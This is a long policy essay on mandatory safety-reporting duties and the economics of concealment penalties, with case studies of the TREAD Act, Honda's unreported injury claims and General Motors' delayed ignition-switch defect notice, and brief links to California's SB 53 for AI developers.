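# Mandatory safety-reporting duties with penalties for concealment, from the TREAD Act to SB 53

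## What a duty to report consists of, and when concealment pays

Mandatory safety-reporting duties require a company to tell a public authority, without being asked, about a defect in its product, or about an injury or incident in which the product played a part. The laws that create these duties usually also punish concealment, which covers failing to report, reporting late, and filing incomplete or false reports, whether deliberately or through carelessness. American makers of vehicles, drugs, medical devices and consumer products have had to file such reports for decades. Congress widened the duty for vehicle makers in 2000 with the TREAD Act (the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation Act). California's SB 53 has applied a similar duty to developers of the largest AI models since January 2026, and New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed AI laws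 with similar provisions.

The duties exist because the company usually learns of a danger first. It receives complaints, warranty claims and test results, sometimes years before a pattern shows up in public statistics. But reporting the danger costs it money in recalls, lost sales and lawsuits, so a regulator that relied on voluntary reports would hear mostly about problems that are cheap to fix.

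### The parts of a duty

Legislators drafting a reporting duty must decide seven things: who must report, what event or knowledge triggers a report, when it is due, which authority receives it, what it must contain, how long the company must keep the underlying records, and what sanction applies to a breach.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the US regulator of household goods, requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report. Several firms may therefore know about the same problem, and a retailer's report can reveal that a manufacturer failed to report it. Penalties can depend on the kind of concealment. Under *Prohibited acts and sanctions*, in the Code of Federal Regulations (the compilation of US agencies' rules), a person who knowingly and willfully falsifies or hides a material fact in certain reports to the Commission faces criminal penalties. A knowing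 failure to report brings civil penalties, and reporting late is itself prohibited.

Record retention matters because without it an investigator may be unable to prove that a report is missing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how developers in safety-critical fields gain by suppressing documentation when nobody requires it, and how lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing.

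How easily a company can argue that it owed no report depends on what triggers the duty. One common trigger is knowledge of a defect. Under *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, a vehicle maker must report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, within five working days after either the company or NHTSA determines that the defect is safety-related. The company usually makes this determination, and while it is still studying the problem, it can say that it has not made one yet.

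A duty triggered by an actual injury leaves less to interpretation. The Food and Drug Administration's rule for drugs under investigation, quoted in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010), calls for a written report of any associated adverse experience that is "both serious and unexpected". The company does not have to conclude that the drug was to blame before the duty applies. Patients, relatives and doctors also know of the event, so concealing it is riskier. The drawback is that the duty begins only after somebody is hurt, and a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not) does not have to be reported. The drug rule partly avoids this by also covering animal tests that suggest a significant risk to people.

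The remaining trigger for a report is a scheduled date. The federal regulation *49 CFR Part 579* covers information that "may help identify defects", and vehicle makers send much of it in periodic early-warning reports of claims, complaints and field data, whether or not the data suggest a defect. Leaving out a claim is a breach even if the vehicle turns out to be sound. Honda broke the law this way for over a decade, and no one had to prove a defect to establish the breach. Routine reports also let the regulator compare data across companies and over time.

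Some evidence from a fairly distant field suggests that requiring companies to publish data routinely helps outsiders notice wrongdoing. *Transparency and the Visibility of Misconduct* (Wagner, Akyildirim and colleagues, 2026) studied 53 countries that began, at different times, to require companies to publish environmental, social and governance data. After a mandate took effect, outside monitors caught significantly more misleading statements on these subjects, especially where scrutiny was strong and the companies were large. Part of the rise could reflect companies making more statements that could be misleading, and greenwashing differs from a safety defect such as a faulty brake.

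### When silence is cheaper

Simple arithmetic shows what a penalty has to achieve. Let C be the cost of reporting, F the fine for concealment, and q the detection probability, that is, the chance that the matter reaches the authority by another route. Concealment here means a deliberate choice. A company that reports pays C. A company that stays silent pays nothing if the secret holds. If it does not, the company pays both C and F, since it still has to carry out the recall. The expected cost of silence is therefore q(C + F), and concealment pays when

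q(C + F) < C, which is the same as F < C(1 − q)/q.

The fraction (1 − q)/q is the odds against detection. At q = 10% those odds are nine to one, so the fine must exceed nine times the cost of reporting before honesty becomes the cheaper course. For a company facing a recall bill of $500 million:

| Detection probability | Fine needed to make concealment unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 1% | more than $49.5 billion |
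| 10% | more than $4.5 billion |
| 20% | more than $2 billion |
| 50% | more than $500 million |
| 90% | more than about $56 million |

Raising the chance of detection from 10% to 20% reduces the fine needed to deter concealment by $2.5 billion. Legislatures generally cap fines, and a company cannot pay more than it owns, so in practice deterrence depends largely on q. For a given fine, the probability of detection must exceed C/(C + F). With the same $500 million at stake and a fine of $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a violation, that probability would have to exceed 99.8%.

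The model leaves out several factors, some of which favor reporting and others concealment. Fear of bad publicity discourages reporting, but exposure after a cover-up may do more damage. Lawsuits also have effects in both directions, because a report gives injured customers evidence, while proof of concealment can enrage a jury. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI systems, describes companies burying the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, a pattern already seen in cyber insurance. The threat of prison changes the calculation for the managers who make the decision, because they would serve the sentence themselves. The model does not apply to honest error, because a company that has overlooked a danger is not deciding whether to conceal it.

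The largest omission is probably the harm that continues while the danger stays hidden. Each new injury adds to the eventual damages and gives the authority another chance to find out, so q tends to rise with time. A company that expects this has a reason to report early, though that reason is weaker for a manager who expects to leave before the danger is discovered.

Competition can also add to C. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability and may publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but it also gives a rival evidence that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. Laboratories with the most valuable leads lose the most from this, so in the model they stay silent more often. The model covers voluntary warnings, and a legal duty would formally remove the choice. But the result is still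 relevant to who should receive a report, because adding a confidential channel in the model makes rivals less likely to accelerate after each public warning.

### Paying less for coming forward

A legislature can also reduce what a company pays when it confesses. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and an authority examines them with probability p. Those it catches pay a sanction s, while those who report themselves pay r and avoid examination. People care only about expected cost, so they report if r is no greater than the expected sanction, ps. Somebody who faces a one-in-ten chance of a $5 billion penalty will confess if confession costs $500 million or less.

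Setting r equal to ps leaves deterrence unchanged, because the expected penalty for the act is the same whether or not the person reports it. Enforcement costs less because the authority no longer spends money examining people who have already confessed. If people dislike risk, there is a further gain, since a certain payment replaces an uncertain penalty. Prison also becomes more useful, because the threat of it makes silence less attractive, but nobody is imprisoned if everyone guilty reports and examinations make no mistakes.

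The condition r ≤ ps has the same form as the one in the recall example, with C in place of r and C + F in place of s. But while a legislature can waive a fine for a company that comes forward, it cannot waive the cost of replacing a defective part without leaving the defect on the road. Leniency can therefore reduce only the penalties included in C. Where most of C is the cost of the recall itself, preventing concealment still requires a high q or a large F.

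Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual laws fell well short of their optimum because those laws gave only modest discounts for confession, even where the chance of punishment for silence was far below 100 percent. They said some people also stay silent because they underestimate the risk of detection or know that their own case is unusually hard to detect. Others do not realize what they have done, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin, so a bigger discount would not lead them to confess.

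Steep discounts are also hard to defend in public. If the probability of detection is 10%, the formula limits an honest company's penalty to a tenth of a caught concealer's, even if people have died. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a more cautious version for AI companies, with reduced penalties or immunity for those that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases.

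### The incentive not to look

The discussion so far assumes that the company knows about the danger, but it may prefer not to know. In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, Arlen and Kraakman (1997) examined what happens when a company is strictly liable for its employees' wrongs, meaning that it pays however careful it was. Monitoring employees then saves the company money by deterring some wrongs, but it also costs the company money by making the remaining wrongs easier for the government to detect. If that cost exceeds the savings, the company is better off not monitoring.

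In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor, and the authorities detect each wrong with probability 1/5. With monitoring, only three break the law, but the detection probability rises to 1/2. If the penalty is $100 million per detected wrong, a company that does not monitor expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × $100 million, or $100 million. A company that monitors expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × $100 million, or $150 million, plus the cost of the monitoring. Doubling the penalty strengthens the incentive not to monitor, because the gap in expected penalties grows from $50 million to $100 million. Hamdani and Klement reach a related conclusion about professional firms, where harsh penalties on the firm as a whole might discourage monitoring for misconduct.

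A company that wants to deter wrongdoing by its employees also faces a credibility problem. It might announce that it will investigate and report every wrong, but once a wrong has happened, reporting it cannot prevent it and only adds to the company's liability. Employees can work this out, so they may not believe the announcement.

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate offenses by staff, but their reasoning carries over fairly well to product safety. A testing program lets a manufacturer fix some defects before sale, but it also leaves a written record of the ones it did not fix. Economists who study disclosure found the same tension. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite 1985) presents a model in which a seller declines to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Polinsky and Shavell explain why. Where disclosure is voluntary, a firm that gets bad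 results can keep quiet, and consumers cannot tell whether it tested. A mandate removes that option, so test results are worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for them. In the extreme case, the duty produces little disclosure because firms have little to report.

That result comes from a model of information for consumers, not reports to a regulator, and the effect disappears where firms are strictly liable to consumers, who then receive compensation whatever the risk. It would also disappear if the government could perfectly regulate testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that real testing rules have gaps. In their examples, bicycle makers had to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers had to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. AI developers have more ways to avoid discovering risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists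 several, including skipping relevant tests, making little effort to draw out dangerous capabilities, and giving outside testers a weaker version of the model.

Arlen and Kraakman would make the penalty depend on whether the company monitored, investigated and reported as the law requires. Take the same $100 million penalty and suppose that proper monitoring costs $50 million. If a company that meets these duties owes nothing further, while one that does not can expect to pay $100 million, monitoring costs less. But a complete exemption would let the company escape the cost of the harm, so it would carry on too much of the risky activity. They therefore prefer a composite scheme, in which penalties are high but companies that did their duty get a large reduction, leaving them to pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. They doubt the alternative of barring the government from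 using a company's own findings against it, since few companies would trust the authorities to ignore what they had just learned. A weakness of the composite scheme is that courts must be able to say what proper monitoring is.

Consumer-product law addresses deliberate ignorance more directly, with a "should have known" standard. Under *Imputed knowledge* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Commission treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would know, including what it would have learned by taking due care to check whether complaints were true. Information also counts as the firm's once it reaches an employee who could reasonably be expected to grasp its significance, so the time limit for reporting may start while a complaint is still in a customer-service inbox. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) includes the same presumed knowledge in its definition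 of a "knowing" violation, which exposes the firm to civil penalties.

The standard works best against a company that received complaints but did not read them. If the company never ran a test that would have revealed the problem, the standard is harder to use, because the regulator must show that a careful company would have run it. This is easier to do for a bicycle brake than for a product whose makers have not yet agreed on how to test it.

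## Vehicle makers' early-warning data under the TREAD Act, and Honda's missing reports

Congress passed the TREAD Act in October 2000, two months after Firestone recalled 14.4 million tires. The treads had been separating from the tires, many of them on Ford Explorers, and some vehicles had rolled over after their drivers lost control. By January 2001, NHTSA knew of reports of 148 deaths and more than 500 injuries, according to *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), a briefing for members of Congress.

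The companies had heard about the tire failures years earlier. According to the House Committee on Commerce's (2000) report on the TREAD Act, Firestone began receiving large numbers of claims in 1996, and Ford dealers in the Middle East reported similar failures from mid-1997. Limited recalls followed in the Middle East, Venezuela, Malaysia and Thailand. NHTSA received neither news of these recalls nor Firestone's internal claims data. It recorded only 46 reports of failure between 1991 and 1999, when Firestone sold about 47 million of the tires, or roughly one report per million tires. When Ford and Firestone analyzed the claims data in the summer of 2000, they found a cluster of claims about 15-inch tires from one plant in Decatur, Illinois.

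Ford testified that it had not known of a defect until it saw those data in July 2000. Senator John McCain, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, found it hard to believe that neither company had known earlier. The consumer group Public Citizen cited a March 1999 Ford memo and told Congress that Ford had replaced the tires abroad without Firestone because Firestone feared that a recall would mean notifying NHTSA. Ford called the replacement program a "customer notification enhancement action".

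The House committee also blamed NHTSA, which had not acted on information that a large insurance company had sent it about the tires. More reporting would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### What vehicle makers must send

Under the TREAD Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 2000, a manufacturer that decides on a safety recall "or other safety campaign" abroad must tell NHTSA within five working days if it sells the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. The same deadline applies when the manufacturer learns that a foreign government has called for such a campaign. A program like Ford's would now count as a safety campaign, whatever the company called it.

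For the early-warning reports, Congress listed the main kinds of data and left NHTSA to write the detailed rule. The first reports covered July to September 2003. A maker of 5,000 or more light vehicles has 60 days after the end of each quarter to send:

- its production figures;
- an entry for each death or injury that a claim or notice blames on a possible defect, with the vehicle's model and identification number, the date and state, the parts allegedly involved, and whether there was a fire or rollover;
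- the numbers of property-damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are reports by dealers and company staff on problems with vehicles in use;
- copies of certain field reports.

The manufacturer must report an alleged defect even if it thinks the allegation is wrong, but the allegation must be in writing. If a driver telephones to say that an airbag failed and she broke her nose, the manufacturer adds one to its count of complaints for the quarter. If her lawyer then writes to demand compensation, the manufacturer must report the accident in a separate entry. Vehicles ten or more years old are exempt.

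NHTSA's Early Warning Division screens the submissions. According to the agency's *Early Warning Reporting Regulations*, staff read a "huge volume" of data and documents alongside owners' complaints and the manufacturers' own communications. The production figures let them turn counts into rates, since 50 injury claims are more worrying for a model that sold 10,000 than for one that sold a million. If a pattern looks suspicious, the agency can open a preliminary evaluation, move on to an engineering analysis and eventually seek a recall.

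### How long the records last

Until 2024, the retention rule, 49 CFR Part 576, required manufacturers to keep records of malfunctions that may affect safety, and the documents underlying their early-warning reports, for five years. In December 2015, Congress told the Transportation Department to extend the period for malfunction records to at least ten years. NHTSA's final rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), took effect almost nine years later, on October 15, 2024. It covers makers of vehicles, tires and child seats, and applies to records they already held on that date.

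NHTSA did not extend the five-year retention period for documents underlying early-warning reports. Some of those documents presumably also count as malfunction records, which companies must keep for ten years, but a company can destroy the rest after five.

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers keep records for at least 20 years, noting that 44% of the 43 defect petitions and investigations then active involved vehicles or equipment that had gone into production more than ten years before. NHTSA replied that many manufacturers keep records for longer than the law requires, and that it can prove a defect from the way a part performs, without design documents. That is a fair answer about proving defects, but it is less convincing about proving concealment, because a company that has concealed something has good reason to destroy its records as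 soon as the law allows.

### What a breach costs

Before the TREAD Act, the maximum civil penalty for a related series of safety violations was $800,000. Congress raised it to $15 million and created a penalty specifically for reporting failures of up to $5,000 per violation per day, with the same cap. By the end of 2014, the cap had reached $35 million and the daily rate $7,000.

The 2015 law that lengthened the retention period also tripled both figures, to $21,000 and $105 million, on condition that NHTSA first publish a rule interpreting the factors it weighs when it sets a penalty. NHTSA (2016) published that rule in March 2016. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalty* section still shows those amounts, but inflation adjustments have since raised them. In July 2026, *Civil and Criminal Penalties* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, listed $27,874 per violation per day and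 $139,356,994 for a related series. These are the 2025 amounts, because the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled the 2026 adjustment. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price data the office needed.

Ford said the Firestone recall cost it $500 million in 2000. If reporting costs a company that much (C) and the fine for concealment (F) equals the cap, the probability of detection needed to deter concealment, C/(C + F), has fallen each time the cap has risen.

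| Period | Cap for a related series | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the TREAD Act | $800,000 | 99.8% |
| TREAD Act, 2000 | $15 million | 97.1% |
| End of 2014 | $35 million | 93.5% |
| From March 2016 | $105 million | 82.6% |
| July 2026 | $139.4 million | 78.2% |

These percentages are probably too high, because a company that hid a defect could also face lawsuits and penalties for more than one series of violations. But even after a 174-fold increase in the cap, the fine alone would deter a company facing a large recall from hiding a defect only if the company thought discovery was quite likely.

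The cap also makes the daily rate almost irrelevant in a big case. If each of Honda's 1,729 missing claims had counted as a separate violation at $7,000 a day, the penalty would have reached the $35 million cap on the third day, and further delay in reporting would not have increased it.

A person who knowingly submits materially false information after certifying it as accurate faces a separate civil penalty of at most $1,364,624, about a hundredth of the cap for failing to report at all.

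### The criminal provision and its safe harbor

When Congress debated the TREAD Act, lying to the federal government was already a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. The Act added section 30170 to the vehicle-safety law, raising the maximum to 15 years in cases where a safety defect had killed or seriously injured someone. Prosecutors must also show that the person broke the general law on false statements in connection with the reporting duties and specifically intended to mislead the Transportation Secretary about the defect. The House Committee on Commerce wrote that recklessness should not be enough. The Attorney General can bring a case under the section only at the Secretary's request.

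The safe harbor protects a person who did not know, at the time of the violation, that it would result in an accident causing death or serious injury, and who corrects the false or missing report within a reasonable time. NHTSA has set that time at 30 calendar days from the date of the false report or the deadline for the missing one. Within those 30 days, the agency must receive a signed document that identifies each false or missing report and supplies the information that should have been reported.

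The committee had expected the time limit to begin later, once the person knew that a defect existed and had seriously injured somebody. NHTSA's fixed period is easier to apply, but it doesn't protect a manager who misleads the agency in January and decides to correct the record in April. Kaplow and Shavell's argument for rewarding confession would support giving that manager some reason to come forward. The safe harbor is also narrow because it removes only the additional criminal penalties. Civil fines and the ordinary law on false statements still apply.

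### How Honda lost track of 1,729 claims

Honda failed to report 1,729 claims and notices of death or injury between July 2003 and June 2014. It reported 1,144 in the same period, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, so about 60% of the total never reached the early-warning database. *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting* (Klein, 2014) gives the best account of how this happened. Thomas Klein was a lawyer at Bowman and Brooke, a firm that Honda asked to investigate the problem in September 2014.

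Honda's law department already had a database of claims when the reporting duty began. Programmers wrote code to extract the reportable cases each quarter and pass them to the office that filed the reports with NHTSA. To separate written claims from telephone calls, the code checked the field that recorded when a written claim arrived. If the field was blank, the code treated the case as oral and left it out.

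The staff who filled in the database did not know this. They often opened a file after a telephone call, before there was a letter to record, and nobody went back to enter the date when a letter arrived. The department wrote a manual for them in 2007 and revised it in 2011, but the people who wrote it did not know why the field mattered either, so neither version explained it.

Another fault was in the hundreds of codes Honda used for types of complaint. Its programmers had to match each code to one of about 20 categories in the federal system. They matched "lack of anti-lock brakes" but not the general heading "brakes", so the report omitted any case that a clerk had filed only under the general heading.

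These two faults accounted for 431 of the missing cases. The other 1,298, three-quarters of the total, resulted from Honda's interpretation of the regulation, which requires a manufacturer to report a "notice received by a manufacturer". Honda excluded documents that its own staff or contractors had sought out. If a caller described an injury and a Honda investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not treat the report as notice, even if it said that the airbag had failed. A Honda fact sheet attributed the 1,729 omissions to "inadvertent data entry and computer programming errors". That description fits the 431 cases but not the rest, which were omitted because of an interpretation Honda had chosen and later admitted was wrong.

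Honda also left out many warranty claims. In a sworn response to NHTSA, Honda (2014) listed omitted claims from customer satisfaction campaigns, special warranty extensions, goodwill repairs, outside service contracts and certified used cars. A manufacturer can use a goodwill repair or a satisfaction campaign to fix a fault without announcing a recall, so some of this data might have been especially useful to an investigator.

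### Who knew, and when

In 2011 a Honda employee noticed that the way one date field was handled might be affecting the early-warning reports, but nobody followed up. That December, Honda gave NHTSA a detailed list of deaths and injuries from ruptured Takata airbag inflators. NHTSA staff compared the list with the early-warning database, could not find about half a dozen of the cases, and called Honda in January 2012. Some of the cars had been too old to require reporting, but age did not explain the other omissions. Honda agreed to investigate and report back but did not do so.

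Honda partly fixed its reporting but did not tell the regulator about the claims it had already failed to report. In March 2012 an office manager told staff to enter every injury claim as a written one, starting with claims from that January. Honda also pulled just over 100 old files for review. But it had searched only for files missing both the oral and the written dates, so it overlooked those with only an oral date. Nobody noticed the problem with the codes.

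Klein could not establish why nobody went back to NHTSA. Some members of the law department knew that more needed to be done, and he suggested that each may have thought somebody else was doing it. NHTSA did not open a formal investigation for more than two and a half years.

By then, outsiders could see the discrepancy. In a letter to NHTSA on October 15, 2014, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) pointed out that Honda had reported 28 death and injury claims in 2013, while General Motors had reported 1,716 and Toyota 1,774. Hyundai sold less than half as many vehicles as Honda but reported 110 claims between the start of 2013 and March 2014, compared with Honda's 34. Relative to sales, Hyundai's rate was more than six times Honda's. NHTSA had all of these figures and could have made the same comparison at any time.

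Honda had started its own review in September, and on October 17 it told the agency about roughly 400 missing claims. NHTSA opened its investigation on October 30, giving the Takata cases and Honda's own disclosures as its reasons in NHTSA's *Honda EWR Reporting* (2014). (EWR stands for early warning reporting.)

Klein concluded that the omissions were not a deliberate attempt at concealment. His reasons are fairly persuasive for the original faults. Staff had left the same date field blank for pressure washers and outboard motors, which are outside the reporting duty. The missing claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales, and the allegations varied. But his firm had a continuing relationship with Honda, and Safety Research & Strategies' *Behind the Honda $70 Million Fine* describes it as a defense litigation firm. His evidence also concerns how the claims first went missing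 and does not explain Honda's silence after January 2012, when it knew that its reports might be incomplete and had promised an answer.

The investigation depended partly on luck, because Honda had kept files for longer than the five years that the rule then required. Klein's team reviewed about 2,300 paper files, some more than ten years old and most from a storage site near Los Angeles. Only five files were missing. If Honda had thrown files away after five years, nobody could have counted the early omissions.

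### Whether the missing reports hid the Takata defect

The unreported claims included one death and seven injuries from ruptured Takata inflators. NHTSA had learned of all eight by another route. Ashley Parham, for example, died in Oklahoma in May 2009 when the airbag in her Honda Accord exploded. Honda sent the agency details that September in a list of inflator ruptures, but left her death out of the early-warning report because the written-claim field was blank.

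Insurance Journal's *Honda Admits Not Reporting U.S. Claims; Could Face Record Fine* (2014) quotes Hank Didier, a lawyer for the family of another woman killed by an airbag, as saying that Honda's failure to report "deprives NHTSA of the ability to protect the public". This seems too strong for the eight Takata cases, since the agency had the information. It applies better to the other 1,700 or so, for which nobody has shown that the agency had another source.

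### The settlement and its critics

Honda settled on December 29, 2014. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, it paid $35 million for the missing death and injury reports and another $35 million for the missing warranty and campaign data. The law capped the penalty for a related series of violations at $35 million, so NHTSA could reach $70 million only by treating the failures as two series. The first payment was about $20,000 for each missing claim.

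Honda also had to supply the missing death and injury reports within 60 days and the remaining data within 180, adopt written procedures that NHTSA could revise, and train its staff every year. It had to undergo two outside audits, one after filing the missing data and one a year after the order. Honda agreed to make the results public and not to claim legal privilege over them. For a company of Honda's size, the audits may have mattered more than the fine, because they made it more likely that any further omission would be discovered. NHTSA closed the case in April 2016 (*Honda EWR Reporting*).

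The U.S. Department of Transportation (2015) presented the settlement as a sign of a tougher approach. NHTSA had issued more than $126 million in civil penalties in 2014, more than it had collected in its previous 43 years. The total included a $3.5 million penalty against Ferrari, which had also failed to submit early-warning reports. The department still thought its powers were too weak and asked Congress for a penalty cap of $300 million, nearly three times what Congress granted a year later.

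Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, thought the penalty was too small. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Honda Fined $70 Million*, he asked how many other deadly defects might be hidden in the unreported claims, and said Honda should waive any time limits on resulting recalls and lawsuits. He also repeated the request in his October letter that the Justice Department open a criminal investigation.

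The consent order left that possibility open, since it released Honda from civil penalties but not from criminal liability. But a case under section 30170 would have been difficult. Prosecutors would have needed a request from the Transportation Secretary and proof that a particular person meant to mislead the government. A defense lawyer could have pointed to Klein's account of blank fields and confused clerks.

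Fiat Chrysler, another of the largest carmakers in the American market, also filed incomplete reports for more than a decade. In 2015 NHTSA noticed a discrepancy in the company's early-warning data and asked about it. Fiat Chrysler then found that it had been underreporting death and injury claims since the duty began in 2003, partly because of faults in its electronic reporting system. In December 2015 it agreed to pay $70 million.

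### Do the data reveal defects?

Sean Kane, a safety researcher, told NPR's Glinton that early-warning reporting was "an honor system" (*Honda Fined $70 Million For Underreporting Safety Issues*). A June 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA lacked effective procedures for checking whether manufacturers' data were complete and accurate, and that it did not follow standard statistical practice when it analyzed them. NHTSA accepted all 17 recommendations.

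Complete data alone would not have been enough. The Center for Auto Safety complained that NHTSA had received 51 early-warning death reports from General Motors and still failed to spot the company's defective ignition switch. The center said the agency never answered its letter on the subject.

The reports are hard to interpret partly because they are numerous and vague. If General Motors' 1,716 claims for 2013 were spread evenly over 20 component categories, each category would contain about 86, before an analyst divided them by model and year. The category records what the claimant alleged, and a person injured in a crash may not know which part failed. Of the 396 unreported Honda claims that Klein analyzed by type, 166 were about airbags that had not deployed. Some of those airbags may have been faulty, while others may have worked as designed, because a minor impact should not set one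 off. The code does not distinguish between these cases, so an analyst has to obtain the underlying file.

NHTSA has defended the early-warning system by noting that manufacturers recalled more than 8 million vehicles for defects in 2008, and that its own investigations had prompted the recalls of most of them. But those investigations also drew on owners' complaints and other sources, so the figure does not show how many defects the agency would have missed without early-warning data. A better test would be to count the investigations that began with an early-warning report of a problem no other source had already raised.

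To keep the data from going unused, Congress required NHTSA in the TREAD Act to specify how it would review the reports and what systems it would use, in the same rule that demanded them. Yet it was a simple check that exposed Honda's omissions. In the ninth year of reporting, two employees compared a list of airbag injuries with the database and noticed that some were missing. The agency then let the matter drop until 2014.

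## General Motors' ignition switch and the penalties for late defect notices

While Honda was filing incomplete early-warning reports, General Motors (GM) was breaking the rule on defect notices. A vehicle maker that finds a safety defect must send NHTSA a defect notice, which starts a recall. GM sent its notice about a faulty ignition switch in February 2014, about 20 months after its engineers had linked the switch to airbags that failed in fatal crashes.

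The five-working-day limit for this notice starts when the defect is determined to be safety-related. International Harvester, a truck maker, asked for 15 days in 1971. Carter (1971), in *FMVSR Interpretation*, replied that the agency would treat the request as a petition to change the rule. The limit has not changed.

The regulation sets no time limit for the determination itself, and at GM only a committee of three vice presidents could make it. Companies have some defensible reasons to wait. Further study may show that fewer cars need repair, and the delay gives the company time to order parts. In December 2013 the manager who ran GM's recall process warned against announcing a safety decision when "we cannot fix the customer vehicles for some period of time".

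### When a company should have known

NHTSA interprets the five-day rule as covering companies that put off deciding whether a defect exists. In its 2020 settlement with Hyundai, NHTSA counted the five days from when the manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. The sentence of the regulation that sets the deadline does not include those words, so they rest on interpretation. According to Safety Research & Strategies, O. Kevin Vincent, then the agency's chief counsel, warned industry lawyers that a company could not hold back a finding while the problem went through a series of committees. *Part I Navigating NHTSA*, an industry guide from the law firm Honigman, accepts that in practice the five days run from the company's decision, but advises that a manufacturer cannot decline to decide once the available information suggests a defect.

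A federal court in Washington accepted the "should have known" principle in 1983, but the government still lost its case over GM's 1980 X-cars, whose rear wheels could lock during braking, both at trial and on appeal. In *United States v. General Motors Corp*, the trial judge, Jackson (1987), summarized the allegation that GM "determined (or should have determined)" before production that parts of the rear brakes were responsible. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the judges contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with two earlier cases in which the record showed many broken wheels and steering parts. The regulator has to prove that a defect exists before it can argue about when the company should have noticed it.

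### What GM's engineers knew

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes the fullest account of the ignition switch, a statement of facts that GM accepted when it settled with prosecutors. The switch turned too easily. GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn the key from "run" to "accessory", and early versions fell short in tests in 2001 and 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and let production go ahead. In the finished cars, a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not deploy in a crash.

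GM fitted the switch to the Saturn Ion from 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt from 2004, and customers soon complained of stalling. In November 2004, engineers opened an inquiry into possible fixes. Because they had decided that stalling was not a safety problem, they could weigh each fix against its cost. They closed the inquiry four months later because no fix offered "an acceptable business case". GM even rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. But the manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that GM should fix the problem whatever the cost.

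In June 2005, two safety executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could switch it off. GM told the press that this was not a safety issue. A senior manager had the word "stall" left out of GM's bulletin to dealers about the problem to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would use that word. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. Only about 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

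The next April, the engineer who had approved the switch ordered a stronger one for new cars but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them.

The recall staff who looked at the problem in 2005 apparently did not realize that the switch also cut power to the airbags, though some GM employees had understood the connection since 2001. Evidence soon accumulated, because the Cobalt's airbag module recorded the ignition position, which was "accessory" or "off" in several fatal crashes. Crashes in the Ion left no such record because its module could not record anything once it lost power. In 2007, a Wisconsin police officer and a team at Indiana University each blamed the ignition position for the airbags' failure in a crash that had killed two teenagers.

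According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014), NHTSA also reviewed data on the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010, and each time decided that it had too little data to open a formal investigation. GM had not told the agency about the defect.

By early 2010, GM had good reason, by its own standard, to classify the ignition switch fault as a safety defect. That year it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was enough to count as a safety defect. The ignition switch fault also caused the loss of power steering, along with other functions.

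GM had meanwhile been training its engineers not to describe problems as defects. Slides from a 2008 training session, which NHTSA attached to its 2014 settlement with the company, listed words to keep out of reports, including "defect", "safety" and "dangerous". Staff could write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Some of the advice was sensible, since measurements help investigators more than adjectives do. But the legal duty to report depends on whether a defect is related to safety, and a company whose engineers avoid both words can more easily say later that nobody had reached that conclusion. NHTSA made GM disavow the guidance in its training.

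### Twenty months outside the recall process

In the spring of 2012, GM engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned and used fish-weighing scales from a bait shop to measure the force. On May 22, a second team confirmed the result with better equipment. GM's procedure called for a first review meeting at this stage. Staff had promptly arranged one in 2005, when the fault seemed less serious, but this time managers and lawyers kept the matter "offline" and met at long intervals. They wanted an affordable repair, enough parts, and an explanation of why newer cars were unaffected.

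In two presentations during this period, GM staff assured NHTSA that the company dealt with safety defects promptly. The second, on November 7, 2013, came a few months after the agency's head of defect investigations had accused GM of being "slow to communicate" and "slow to act". According to GM's slides, the company took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall after a problem entered the formal recall process. The ignition switch had reached its first review meeting two days before the presentation, and GM took 87 days from that meeting to decide on a recall.

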